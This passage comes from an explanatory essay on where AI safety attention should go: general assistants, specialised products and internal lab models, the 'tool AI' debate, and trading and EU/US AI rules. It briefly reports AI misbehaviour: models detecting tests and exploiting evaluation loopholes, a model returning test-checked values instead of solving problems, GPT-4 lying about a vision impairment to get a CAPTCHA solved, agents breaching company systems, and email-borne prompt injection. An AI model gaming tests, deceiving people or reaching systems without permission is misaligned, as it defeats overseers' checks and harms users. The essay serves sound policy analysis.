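If general assistants dominate, safety attention should shift to the few models behind them. Researchers would need to know whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended, even when it could do otherwise unnoticed. Security would also matter more, because an attacker who hides instructions in an email might turn an assistant's access against its user. Someone would also have to oversee the assistants' work, which is too varied to control with a simple numerical limit.

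These models are harder to test than a route planner, which cannot recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for general-purpose models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. But a developer can fix a problem in its model for every user at once.

If specialised products on general-purpose models dominate, both the model and the product need attention. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000, and the product's limits fail to block one in 100 of those attempts. Harm then occurs in one task in 100,000. Cutting either failure rate tenfold would reduce that to one in a million, but improving the model would protect the customers of every product that uses it, not just one vendor's.

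That multiplication assumes the two layers fail independently. If the vendor uses a second copy of the same model to check the first, the same flaw could make both fail, and the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. A limit in ordinary software, such as a cap on refunds, is much less likely to share the model's flaws.

Shared flaws can also make each failure worse. Patients can go elsewhere if one hospital's software stops working, but not if a faulty model update disables different vendors' products in every hospital in the city. The formula for expected harm accounts for this only if the average harm includes such joint failures. Vendors could reduce the risk by installing updates at different times and keeping a second developer's model as a backup. They would also need a way to report flaws to the model's developer, who could then warn everyone else.

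### Danger where little money is made

A model that a laboratory uses only for its own research earns nothing directly. It may still be more capable than anything on sale and have access to the laboratory's code and computers. If it helps to train the next model, a flaw it introduces could end up in millions of copies. This is probably the most serious objection to using economic value to decide which systems need the most safety attention. The ranking could include the future revenue that an internal model makes possible, but outsiders have no good way to estimate it.

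There is already some evidence of the risk. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superhuman AI, says that in July 2025 two OpenAI researchers described using the company's latest agent to train a better version of itself. One of the models that entered real companies' systems during Anthropic's security tests was unreleased.

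Some dangerous capabilities are narrow, which weakens the case that specialised AI is safer. A program that designs toxins could have a tiny market and still do enormous harm. Drexler thought AI services would be easier to control than a single powerful agent, because developers could limit each service's task, information and resources. But he warned that services could empower bad actors and help people build dangerous agents.

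Critics of his proposal worried that the dangerous services could arrive first, because finding flaws in software or designing a pathogen is a technical problem, while helping governments agree on safety rules takes broad judgement. This worry now applies to general-purpose models too. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

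The critics also argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, but that weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. The program that coordinates them might need to plan over long periods, and it could become the kind of agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

Defenders replied that the coordinator could consist of limited services, that a service with a short deadline has less use for extra resources, and that people could monitor which services the coordinator calls. They also expected people to keep making the important decisions, with AI advising them. The critics thought this would leave people with about as much control as a board of directors has over a chief executive. Much of this dispute depends on how well long, complicated work divides into short tasks, which experiments could test.

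One critic argued that general agents could deserve more attention than services even if services came first. If agents are ten times as dangerous, which is a guess, they account for more expected harm once the chance that someone eventually builds them exceeds 10%. That chance now seems well above 10%, because companies already sell general agents, though much weaker ones than the critic had in mind.

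### Would it be safer to build only tools?

The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre lead the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. They want companies to build tools instead of general agents. Aguirre thinks AI is most dangerous when it combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A system that lacks one of these should be easier to control and could still be very useful. This meaning of "tool" is broader than Karnofsky's, which covered only systems that leave the action to a person. A robotaxi could qualify because it only drives, even though it acts by itself.

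Part of the case for tools is that people want particular results, such as better diagnoses or bigger harvests, and specialised systems might deliver these. Some value would be lost under Aguirre's proposal, but perhaps less than RAND's comparison of Tool World and Agent World suggests, because Tool World gives up all AI that replaces workers, while Aguirre's proposal would allow narrow systems that work alone.

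*Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that developers can't make a model behave like a tool just by wanting it to. It predicts that training for effectiveness will make models more persistent and more like agents. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned the values a test was checking for instead of solving the problem, although nobody had asked it to cheat. In an earlier test, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment so that a human worker would solve an online puzzle for it.

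Both examples come from general-purpose models, so they are decent evidence that instructions alone won't make such a model a safe tool, but weaker evidence that systems trained for one job are unsafe. A narrow program can also reach its goal in an unwanted way, as Dou and colleagues' trading programs did when they learned not to compete, but the possible harm is easier to predict.

The other difficulty is commercial. *Aren't AIs just tools?* points out that users and investors want agents, and Gwern expected agents to beat tools in the market for similar reasons. A company that built only tools would lose business to rivals, so the proposal probably needs laws that bind every company. Such laws would be hard to write because a vendor can turn a specialised product into a general assistant by giving it more tools and permissions, and users of an open-weight model can do the same. A limit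 on the computing power used in training would be easier to enforce, but a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year as training methods improve.

### Rules for uses and rules for models

Current laws and commitments treat narrow and general AI differently. Some cover a particular use, regardless of the software used, while others cover the developers of general-purpose models.

| | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
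|---|---|---|
| **SEC Rule 15c3-5** | Orders that brokers send to American securities markets | In force |
| **EU kill-function rule** | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | In force |
| **EU AI Act, model duties** | General-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| **EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses** | Uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Begins on 2 December 2027 |
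| **EU AI Act, high-risk AI inside regulated products** | Products that already have their own safety laws | Begins on 2 August 2028 |
| **White House commitments** | Six American AI companies | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

Trading has the most direct controls. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that under Rule 15c3-5, a broker must block orders that would exceed a preset financial limit, look like duplicates, or have an implausible price or size. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. The rule applies whether a person or a program chose the order, so the same limits would apply to a language model that traded shares.

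But the rule doesn't cover ordinary futures contracts, which the selling program in the flash crash was trading. Firms can also comply badly. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, almost two years before Knight's loss. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, still lists firms that exempt some orders from price checks or set unreasonable capital limits.

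In Europe, a trading firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a single decision must be enough to withdraw everything, even if carrying it out takes more than one button. The legal text, *Resilience of Trading Systems*, also requires firms to be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader or client behind it. Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, so a kill switch would have stopped Knight's losses from growing but left it with the shares it had already bought.

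Firms must therefore try to prevent errors as well. Britain kept a copy of the European rules, and the FCA's *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017) requires firms to set out how they will test an algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it. These rules predate the spread of language models and don't mention AI. In February, ESMA (2026) published a non-binding briefing for national supervisors that discusses AI. The law firm Macfarlanes reports that firms should now consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their yearly self-assessments.

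The EU AI Act covers both a specialised product and the general-purpose model it is built on. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risk they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The consultancy DPO Centre says developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess risks, report incidents and protect the models from attack.

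The European Commission's *AI Act* lists recruitment software, credit scoring and safety components in transport among high-risk uses. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that a substantial change to a high-risk system may require a new assessment. A vendor that replaced the model in a credit-scoring product might therefore need to have the product reassessed.

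The model layer currently has far more protection than the product layer. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows enforcement of the model rules starting 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply. The EU postponed the high-risk rules this year, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

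Many specialised products will remain outside the high-risk rules even in 2028. A shop's refund agent has to tell customers that they are dealing with AI, but it probably won't count as high-risk. When the Commission was preparing the law, the estimate was that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. Having no requirements is reasonable for a spam filter, but less reassuring if thousands of low-risk products run on one model and could share a flaw.

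The United States relies on voluntary commitments for its leading developers. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general. The companies promised internal controls on their models' capabilities and alignment, independent audits and a board committee to review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

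In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold their board reviews by then too. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

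One of the promised controls is meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording isn't limited to models on sale, so it could also apply to models inside laboratories, where revenue doesn't indicate risk. But the companies would largely be checking themselves. Duball describes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff raised months before the attack on Hugging Face.

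Lawsuits could put more pressure on developers than the accord does. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, in which the plaintiffs argue that the company is responsible even though its agents acted autonomously. If they win, developers would have a financial reason to control models during testing, before the models bring in any revenue.
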